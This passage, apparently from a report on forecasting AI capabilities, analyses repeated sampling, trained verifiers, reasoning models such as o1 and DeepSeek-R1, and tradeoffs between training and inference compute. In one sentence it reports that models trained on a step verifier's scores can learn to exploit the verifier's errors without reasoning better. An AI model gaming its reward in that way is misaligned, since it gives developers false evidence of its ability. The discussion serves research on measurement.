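At p = 0.02 and f = 0.01, about 67% of passing samples are correct. If the system picks a passing sample at random, drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes but never raises accuracy above 67%. At p = 0.001, the limit is 9%. Problems with p this low account for much of the growth in coverage at large k, and they need an especially accurate check.

Tests can reject correct programs too. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had at least one supposedly correct reference solution that failed the tests, in some cases because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. A model with 250 attempts has more chances to pass such tests by luck, although the results were similar when those issues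 were removed.

### Trained verifiers

Most questions don't come with tests. For these, a developer can train a model to estimate whether an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used it to test this idea with models from the GPT-3 family:

1. They trained a generator on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
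2. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels from the problem and the solution.
4. For each test problem, they drew 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was trained on the same problems and gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equal to a thirtyfold increase in model size. Under the 2N approximation, and ignoring the compute used to process the question, generating and scoring 100 solutions takes about seven times as much inference compute as one answer from the larger model. With too little training data, the verifier didn't help, because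 it learned to recognise particular answers before learning to recognise good reasoning.

The paper also contains an extrapolation much like the one for MATH. Cobbe and colleagues assumed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K with a single answer per problem. The estimate was much too high, since the 540-billion-parameter Minerva came within two points of 80% in 2022, though nearly 20 of its points came from majority voting. But Cobbe and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and made it partly to show why better use of inference was worth pursuing.

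Their verifier learned only from whether the final answer was right, so solutions that reached it through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a verifier on individual steps instead. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions from a model based on GPT-4, marking each solution up to its first mistake. The researchers concentrated on wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, because best-of-n is most likely to select these by mistake.

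The step verifier scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps rated at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.13. A single doubtful step can therefore rule out an otherwise convincing solution.

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and used a step verifier to choose one solution per problem. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of the problems. The step verifier beat both majority voting and a verifier trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Its score was about nine points above the June 2023 record, which apparently came from majority voting. That gain is near the low end of what Steinhardt had expected from better selection. The verifier's training data included labelled solutions to the other 4,500 MATH test problems, so the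 forecasting contest didn't count its score.

The step verifier's advantage held on recent exams that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Given 100 samples for each of 234 questions, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the final-answer verifier 63.8% and voting 61.3%. But a trained verifier can do worse than voting, as the final-answer verifier did on the calculus questions, where it scored 68.9% and voting scored 80.0%.

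Brown and colleagues got much less from a general-purpose reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. They used it to choose the best sample and to weight votes, and compared both methods with ordinary voting. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over that range, the largest increase in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The hundredfold increase in inference compute produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, but the number answered correctly after selection rose by only about one.

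### When more samples make selection worse

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that get high verifier scores. Best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score, so generating more samples increases the chance of picking one that the verifier has badly overrated, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

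Suppose 2% of samples are correct and 0.1% are wrong answers that the scorer ranks above every correct one. The scorer ranks all other wrong answers below the correct ones.

| Samples | At least one correct | Highest-scored sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 79% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | under 0.01% |

With 100 samples, the scorer looks almost perfect. With 10,000, it nearly always picks a wrong answer, even though the model and the scorer haven't changed. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first three rows would predict the wrong direction for the next change.

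*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, ICLR 2026) analysed the worst case for both methods. It showed that majority voting can keep failing however many samples it uses, because several wrong answers may each be more common than the correct one. Weighting the votes by a perfectly accurate score doesn't always fix this, because wrong answers that get some credit can still win if they appear often enough.

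For best-of-n, Di and colleagues allow the system to submit m answers chosen from n samples. Once n is large enough to find the correct answer, the worst-case chance that none of the m answers is correct is at least proportional to

√(nε²/m)

until it reaches a constant level. Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error over the model's samples, with scores running from 0 to 1. The error bound grows with n because the average says little about rare answers. If ε is 0.01, an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples can have a score that is off by the full range without raising the average error above ε². A small n is unlikely to include such an answer, but a large n probably will.

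Di and colleagues proposed Best-of-Majority, which first discards answers that make up less than a chosen share of the samples, then submits the highest-scored of the rest. Its error bound depends on 1/p instead of n, where p is the probability of the correct answer, so the bound stops growing as the system draws more samples. If p is 0.02 and n is 5,000, this makes the scorer's contribution to the bound about ten times smaller, leaving aside constants. They also proved that no method can have a substantially better worst-case bound.

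In practice, the improvement was small. On MATH-500, with 500 samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and one submitted answer, best-of-n scored 83.6% and voting 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, so it solved at most five more problems than voting. On problems from the 2024 AIME, best-of-n tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples, which is consistent with the theory, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady.

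The threshold filters out rare wrong answers, but it also discards rare correct ones. To guarantee that the threshold keeps the correct answer, a user would need to know roughly how often the model produces that answer, and nobody knows this in advance for a new problem. Best-of-Majority makes large samples safer to use, but it can't recover correct answers that appear once in thousands of attempts.

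Lightman and colleagues' step verifier kept extending its lead up to 1,860 samples, while the reward model that Brown and colleagues used stopped helping by about 100. The studies used different generators as well as different scorers, but they suggest that the useful number of samples depends heavily on the verifier's quality.

Training a model against a learned verifier carries a similar risk. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how its predecessors, models trained directly on a step verifier's scores, can learn to exploit the verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes programmed checks for individual steps to avoid this. These checks don't rely on a model's judgement, but they cover only properties a programmer can specify.

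### Guessing also raises coverage

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that prints all of them has a pass@1000 score of 100% without any mathematical ability. Solving a problem this way depends entirely on picking the right number from the list.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) listed the most common answers in the MATH training set and submitted the same list for every problem. This outperformed repeated sampling from every Pythia model, including the 160-million-parameter one, whose coverage had risen from 0.27% to 57%. When they read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the correct answer, the reasoning was wrong in nine.

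Stronger models do better than guessing, but by less than their coverage suggests. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage, and the list of common answers reached 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from its first ten samples.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the list, because its 1,000 answers are all different while a model often repeats itself. A model can also reach a rare correct answer through valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the reference answer and found valid reasoning in 96, including most of the solutions to problems the model rarely solved. The two findings are compatible because GSM8K is easier than MATH and Llama is much stronger than Pythia.

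Guessing is a much smaller concern for programs and proofs, because a list of common answers won't contain a working repair for a particular piece of software. Guessing can still succeed when the tests are weak. Li and colleagues removed CodeContests problems whose tests all expected the same output, since a program could pass them by always printing "YES".

### Which score to forecast

Sampling raises usable performance most on tasks where the model occasionally succeeds and the user can check answers easily and reliably, such as formal proofs and software with thorough tests. On SWE-bench Lite, the increase from 15.9% to 56% amounts to about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, more than on any benchmark in the AISI comparison. Sampling helps much less when the user can't check the answers.

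When no reliable check exists, a better verifier could narrow the gap between coverage and selected accuracy, raising scores suddenly and sharply without any increase in the generator's training compute. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that a proof checker could choose among samples. A forecaster can use coverage to estimate the potential gain, but should first subtract what guessing would achieve and allow for the verifier's mistakes.

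Until such a verifier exists, coverage doesn't measure what a user can get from the model. Brown and colleagues compare DeepSeek's 56% on SWE-bench Lite, where it had 250 chances to pass the grading tests, with a record of 43% for a single attempt by a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same software tools and one attempt each, DeepSeek solved 15.9%, GPT-4o 24.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7%. A forecaster who added the 56% to a chart of single-attempt scores would show a 40-point improvement over DeepSeek's own single-attempt result, even though the model hadn't changed.

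The comparison can still be useful to someone who has the tests. Five attempts by DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt by Claude solved 26.7% for $51. Repeated sampling from the weaker model was therefore the better purchase for that user, although Claude was better for a user who must submit one untested repair.

A forecast has to specify how many answers the system may submit and what information it may use to choose them. AlphaCode's rules allowed ten submissions, chosen using only the example tests. Under such rules, a developer can draw a million private samples and count them as inference compute, and the score is still comparable with that of a competitor who writes ten programs by hand.

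## Longer reasoning traces and models trained to use them

Majority voting and best-of-n use extra inference compute to produce more answers. A model can also use the extra compute to produce one longer answer, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and backtracking when one looks wrong. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this sequential scaling, and they call drawing independent samples parallel scaling. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long traces, which has raised scores on hard mathematics problems far more than voting over answers from a model without this training.

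### What a longer trace makes possible

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, because every token passes through the same layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't work out the answer within a single token. When it writes down intermediate results, later tokens can use them, so a long trace allows many more consecutive steps. Sampling many separate answers doesn't add consecutive steps, because no answer can build on another.

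Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. The whole solution is then right 35% of the time. If the model also checks every step, catches 80% of its errors and redoes those steps once, each step is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and the whole solution is right 75% of the time. If a check takes as many tokens as a step, the trace is about twice as long. Two unchecked samples would use about the same number of tokens, and the chance that at least one is right would be 58%.

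The advantage of checking grows with the number of steps. With 50 steps, an unchecked solution is right 0.5% of the time and a checked one 24%. A user would need about 54 unchecked samples for a 24% chance that at least one was correct, and would still have to find it. The example assumes the model can recognise its own mistakes. GPT-2 probably couldn't, which would explain why writing out solutions lowered its score on MATH.

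DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters per token. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that is 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote 711 tokens per problem. An answer of that length from R1 would take 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, about a twelfth as much.

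Very long traces take more compute than these figures suggest, because 2N leaves out attention. For a model with a width of 8,192, attention adds about a third to the compute for one trace of 64,000 tokens, but only 0.5% for 64 samples of 1,000 tokens each. The long trace also takes more time, since a server can generate the samples in parallel.

### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Researchers first obtained reasoning traces by prompting models with worked examples, as Wang and colleagues did, or with an instruction to think step by step. Developers also trained models on human-written solutions. DeepSeek's researchers argue that these are poor examples to learn from, because people tend to leave out the checking and the false starts.

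Reinforcement learning doesn't need written solutions. The model generates its own traces, and a program rewards those that end in a correct answer. OpenAI used this approach for o1, which it released in September 2024, but described it only in outline. DeepSeek published its procedure for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1:

1. Start with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and prompt it to write its reasoning before its answer.
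2. Draw 16 outputs for each question at temperature 1.
3. Use a program to reward correct answers and the required format. For programming questions, the program runs tests.
4. Calculate each output's advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
5. Adjust the weights to make outputs with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable, with limits on how far the model can move.
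6. Repeat for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

If 4 of the 16 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct output. Training therefore has to start with questions the model can already solve some of the time, although progress on those may help it solve harder ones.

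R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. Its single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final figure as 71.0%. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often, though longer outputs would contain more of them anyway. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000.

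This took little training compute. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if every output during reinforcement learning had reached the maximum length, generating and training on the outputs would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, excluding attention, or 2% as much. DeepSeek puts the cost of this stage for R1-Zero and R1 together, including data preparation, at $294,000 in processor rental. A curve based on training compute would have predicted almost no improvement, as it would have for Minerva's technical training.

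*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that accuracy and response length also rose together in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because their outputs became repetitive as they got longer. But size wasn't the only obstacle. When DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version.

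A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger model's traces, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning, and it scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A model can therefore learn from suitable data to use long traces, without undergoing reinforcement learning itself.

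### What o1 and R1 scored

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported o1's results on the 2024 AIME, and DeepSeek later tested R1 on the same exam:

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 samples | Gain from voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |

OpenAI also drew 1,000 samples per problem from o1 and used a trained scorer to choose among them, which raised the score to 93%. The GPT-4o figure in the table comes from OpenAI's appendix, while its main text gives 12%.

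With one sample per problem, o1 scored 65 points more than GPT-4o. Drawing 64 samples from GPT-4o raised its score by only 4 points. On DeepSeek's set of 2024 competition problems, R1 scored 61.8%, and GPT-4o scored 24.7% with one answer. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though they contained more tokens in total than one R1 trace. So the number of tokens alone doesn't determine the score, but GPT-4o and R1 differ in much more than how they use tokens.

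Several generations of models have since replaced o1 and R1. Many newer models have a reasoning-effort setting that lets users choose roughly how much the model writes before it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million.

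Larger token budgets also raised FrontierMath scores for the leading models that McFadyen and colleagues tested in 2026, but those budgets covered repeated answers as well as longer traces.

### Separating training from trace length

Reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning, which uses training compute, and through longer traces, which use inference compute. Comparing long and short traces from the same model doesn't separate the two effects, because the model writes more on harder problems. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Long traces therefore tend to come from problems the model often gets wrong, even if the extra length helps.

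An experimenter has to vary the trace length on the same problems instead. They can shorten a trace by cutting it off at a token limit, which forces the model to answer with what it has worked out so far. To lengthen a trace, they can block the marker that ends the reasoning and add "Wait". Accuracy rose with the enforced length in a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of training, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off some traces that would have reached a correct answer. But the model kept training under the new limit, so the jump doesn't show how much the extra length would have added on its own.

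In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated how much reinforcement learning and longer traces each contributed to the improvement in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He used Epoch AI's tests of the model at different reasoning lengths and compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. For each benchmark, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores and measured how far the older model fell below it at the same number of tokens. He credited that gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer traces.

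| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer traces (points) | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest traces were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI had earlier compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned off, and credited about half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. But even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote about twice as much, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length. Ord's method corrects for this, but his figures overstate the contribution of reinforcement learning if Anthropic made other improvements between the two models.

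Ord's shares still depend on the order in which he counts the gains. He first counts the gain from training at the old trace length, then the gain from longer traces. Counting in the opposite order would require knowing how the older model performs with traces 30 times as long. If those had raised its MATH score by only 5 points, he would attribute 5 of the 34 points to length and 29 to reinforcement learning. Dividing Minerva's improvement between technical training and voting raised the same problem, but the overlap is probably much larger here because reinforcement learning made the long traces useful.

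A forecaster who knew only how many tokens future models would use, and applied that budget to the older model, would therefore have predicted too small a gain, as would one who knew only that training compute would rise by 1% or 2%. Predicting the improvement required knowing that developers would train models to use longer traces, and roughly how well that training would work.

### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

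OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. In both charts, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord reads the inference chart as showing a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute. That is 30 points per tenfold increase, so each 10-point gain takes about 2.15 times as much compute. If reaching 20% takes 1 unit of compute per problem, 30% takes 2.15, 70% takes 46 and 80% takes 100. Going from 70% to 80% therefore takes 46 times as much additional compute as going from 20% to 30%, although the two steps look the same on the chart.

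On the other chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that this slope is half as steep as the inference chart's and concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. His rounded readings imply about 4,000 times. A later OpenAI chart fits his figure better, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% for 10,000 times the compute. Epoch AI points out that these slopes come from a few points on axes without numbers, and that better training algorithms can make the line much steeper.

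Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, notes that repeated sampling produces much the same shape. The coverage curves of Brown and colleagues are also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. A straight line therefore doesn't show whether a reasoning model outperforms repeated sampling. Ord guesses that o1 does, but says OpenAI's charts give little evidence of this.

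A straight line can simply reflect the mix of problems in a benchmark. Suppose a model solves each problem once its trace reaches a certain length, and these lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. Each tenfold increase in the token limit then adds 50 percentage points to the score until the model has solved every problem. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a similar relationship from a more detailed theory, in which a model's reasoning is a random search through a network of skills.

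Ord recommends comparing models at the same inference compute and checking whether one model's performance rises faster with added compute or reaches a higher ceiling. He criticises the early results of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The model scored 88%, compared with 32% for o1, but to reach that score it used more than 1,000 times the compute of o1's cheapest setting. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark, and there were no results for the two models at the same cost.

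The o3 run cost an estimated $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later raised its estimate for o3's cheaper setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and Ord (2025) inferred from this that the more expensive setting cost $30,000. He told 80,000 Hours that o3 had written as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could do in minutes.

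Ord's argument applies to training compute too. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he uses the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he says that all forms of compute scaling need exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains. But a developer pays for training once and for a longer trace every time someone uses the model.

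Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. The reasons include cheaper computation per token, smaller models that match older large ones, and models that reason more concisely. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 cost only about a third as much as o4-mini. That saving came entirely from using fewer tokens, since GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth as many and its price per token was nearly three times higher.

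The two arguments are compatible, because Ord describes the cost of moving up a curve at one moment and Epoch AI describes how the curve shifts over time. If scores rise 30 points per tenfold increase in compute and the cost of any given score falls fivefold each year, the score achievable on a fixed budget rises about 21 points a year. At any one time, though, gaining another 30 points still takes ten times the spending. The steady yearly rise can't continue once scores approach 100%.

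### Where longer traces stop helping

Reasoning models improve most on problems that require many steps with a definite answer. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, and compared their scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 29.7 |
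| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 5.2 |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | 2.3 |

A longer reasoning trace doesn't provide a fact the model never learned, which probably explains the small gain on SimpleQA. Software repair is different because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it. Checking each attempt took too long, and DeepSeek expected more training to help. The differences also reflect R1's other training, so they don't measure the effect of trace length alone.

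Extra reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose each further round of checking corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.2 and spoils a correct one with probability 0.05. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%, wherever it starts. More checking therefore helps on hard problems where initial accuracy is 30%, but on easy ones where it is 95%, one extra round lowers accuracy to 91% and later rounds lower it further. In a real model, these probabilities would differ from problem to problem.

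DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions, though it describes this as wasting tokens rather than reducing accuracy. On harder problems, a trace can go wrong early and keep building on the mistake. Drawing a new sample then works better than extending the trace. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, R1 solved an average of about 24 with one sample per problem. With 64 samples per problem, it solved 27 at least once, and with voting, it solved 26.

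### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it produce in one sample answers that the base model would have found in many. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of samples and training raises this to 90%. The trained model looks far better with one sample, but most of the difference disappears with 100, because the base model then has an 87% chance of finding the answer at least once.

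*DeepSeek-R1* contains evidence for both views. It says that pretrained models already have great potential for complex reasoning. The base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, and the researchers think this enabled it to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. The small amount of compute used for reinforcement learning also supports this view, as does the method's inability to learn from a question until at least one sample succeeds. But the paper also describes checking and backtracking as strategies that developed during reinforcement learning.

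Epoch AI argues that more reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks they previously couldn't complete with any amount of inference compute. It cites as examples many of the tasks that the organisation METR uses to measure how long a piece of work AI systems can complete. It agrees with Ord that much of this improvement comes from making longer outputs useful, since these tasks often need many steps.

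Comparing pass@k for the base model and the trained model as k grows can test whether training only makes existing solutions more frequent. If so, the base model should eventually catch up. It could even overtake the trained model if training had made some rare but correct approaches disappear. Lucky guesses inflate coverage on mathematics exams, so formal proofs or well-tested programs would give a fairer comparison.

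For long tasks, it matters much less in practice whether training adds a new ability or draws out one the base model already had. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 500 steps without an error about once in 10²³ attempts. It can technically produce the solution, but nobody could draw enough samples to find it. If training teaches the model to catch its mistakes, the task becomes possible in practice.

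The disagreement matters more for predicting what further reinforcement learning will do. If it only makes existing solutions more frequent, single-sample scores should level off near the base model's coverage (excluding lucky guesses), and further progress would need a better base model. If it adds abilities, scores could rise well past that level without more pretraining. A forecaster could check which happens by measuring the base model's coverage before the training starts and comparing later scores with it.

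## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute

If extra samples or longer traces raise a model's score, a developer can reach the same score with less training compute by using more inference compute on each question. The usual rule of thumb is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Individual measurements vary far more than this range. Easy questions need very little extra inference compute, and on the hardest ones no amount makes up for the missing training.

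### Constant-score curves

A constant-score curve joins all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per question that give the same benchmark score. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the curve's steepness is the exchange rate, the number of OOM of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute. In the straight-line formula S = a + b log₁₀ C + g log₁₀ B, the curve is a straight line and the exchange rate is b/g everywhere. Measured curves bend and are roughly L-shaped.

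For an invented example, suppose a model scores 60% whenever

(log₁₀ C − 23)(log₁₀ B − 13) = 1

where C is training compute and B is inference compute per question, both in FLOP.

| Training compute | Inference compute per question | Exchange rate at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.25 |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| 1.8 × 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 16 |

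Cutting training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP takes three times as much inference compute. Cutting it by another factor of three takes ten times as much, and a further cut of less than half takes a hundred times as much. On the chart, the curve drops steeply just to the right of 10²³ FLOP, bends around 10²⁴ and is almost flat after that. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP never reaches 60%, however long it runs. At the high end of training compute, more training saves almost no inference compute, because the model still has to write an answer.

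The span is the part of the curve where trading training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, is worthwhile. Villalobos and Atkinson end it where replacing one order of magnitude (OOM) of either input takes six OOM of the other. In the example, the span covers about two OOM of training compute, from 2.6 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two OOM of inference compute.

The exchange rate depends on whether inference is measured in FLOP or in samples. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data, one with a tenth of the parameters of the other. The smaller model takes a tenth of the training compute and a tenth of the compute per token. If it needs 100 samples to match one answer from the larger model, it uses ten times as much inference compute. The exchange rate, in orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, is then 1 in FLOP and 2 in samples. If the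 developer shrinks the data along with the model, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a tenth of the training compute gives a model about a third as large, and counting samples overstates the rate by 0.5 instead of 1.

### Search in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 agents with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and calculated Elo ratings from about 700 million matches between them. During training, each agent searched a tree of 64 positions before every move. For the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions without retraining the agents.

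Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search compute. One order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaced about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute. This held until the search covered only a single position and could not be reduced further.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected play to need much less compute than training, as it does in absolute terms. Searching one position takes about 4 million FLOP for one of his small networks, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), so a 512-position search takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, while his largest training runs took 10¹⁷. His explanation is that a search only has to improve play in one position, whereas training has to improve it in every position the agent might meet.

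Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended his experiment and fitted the formula

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where M is the number of positions searched, E is a constant, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Leaving aside the size of the network, the exchange rate is the slope of σ₁ divided by the slope of σ₂, so it changes as either curve flattens.

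They found that for weak agents, a little over 1.6 OOM of search replaced one OOM of training. For strong agents, 1.1 OOM of search replaced 1.6 OOM of training, or about 0.7 OOM of search per OOM of training. Jones's rate of 1.2 lies between the two. The rate therefore more than halved as the players improved, even with one game and one algorithm. Near perfect play, more training could no longer replace search, because larger networks stopped improving at about 500 Elo points below perfection unless they also searched more.

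### Estimates by technique

Villalobos and Atkinson fitted similar curves to published results for other techniques. The table gives the largest tradeoff they found for each technique. The last column is calculated from the other two, except for tree search, where the largest figures come from players of different strength.

| Technique | Training compute (OOM) | Inference compute (OOM) | Inference per OOM of training |
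|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search (Hex) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 2 |

They give no figures for chain of thought, because they treated it as something a model either uses or doesn't.

The top two techniques do the opposite of sampling: they save inference compute by using more training compute. Pruning repeatedly deletes the weights closest to zero and retrains the model. Deleting 20% each time until a tenth of the weights are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The data for this come from image models.

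According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, more training data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. The term for model size, 406.4/N^0.34, stays the same however much data the model is trained on. Below about 2.9 billion parameters, this term alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire excess loss, so the formula implies that no amount of data would let a model that small match Chinchilla.

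Both repeated-sampling estimates come from AlphaCode and use the same models and programming problems, but they differ in how many submissions are allowed. When the system can submit every sample and keep whichever passes, six orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute can replace three OOM of training compute. When it can submit only ten samples, more inference can replace at most one OOM of training compute. Verification therefore affects how much training compute can be replaced even more than it affects the rate of exchange.

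The six-OOM figure is also the weakest in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extrapolating their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and say they have low confidence in it. When they tried the same model on Minerva's mathematics results, coverage levelled off after enough samples. Some AlphaCode programs also pass the tests despite being incorrect, which makes sampling look more productive than it is.

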